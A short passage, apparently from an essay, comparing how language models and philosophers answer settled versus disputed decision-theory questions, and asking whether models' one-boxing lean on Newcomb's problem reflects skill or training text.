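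With both kinds of question, one can check whether models that do better on the settled ones tend to favour a particular view on the disputed ones. Among the models tested, those that were better at the settled questions leaned more towards the one-boxer's way of reasoning. Someone who accepts Shulman's plan might take this as evidence for one-boxing, since the plan is to trust the systems that do best where answers can be checked.

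Philosophers, though, seem to show the opposite pattern. Decision theorists, who are presumably better than other philosophers at the settled questions, were much more likely to favour two-boxing in the 2020 survey. Skill may not explain either group's opinion, since the models learned from text that may favour one-boxing, and decision theorists learned from teachers who mostly favoured two-boxing. The settled questions can't show which group has been misled, because one-boxers and two-boxers give the same answers to them.
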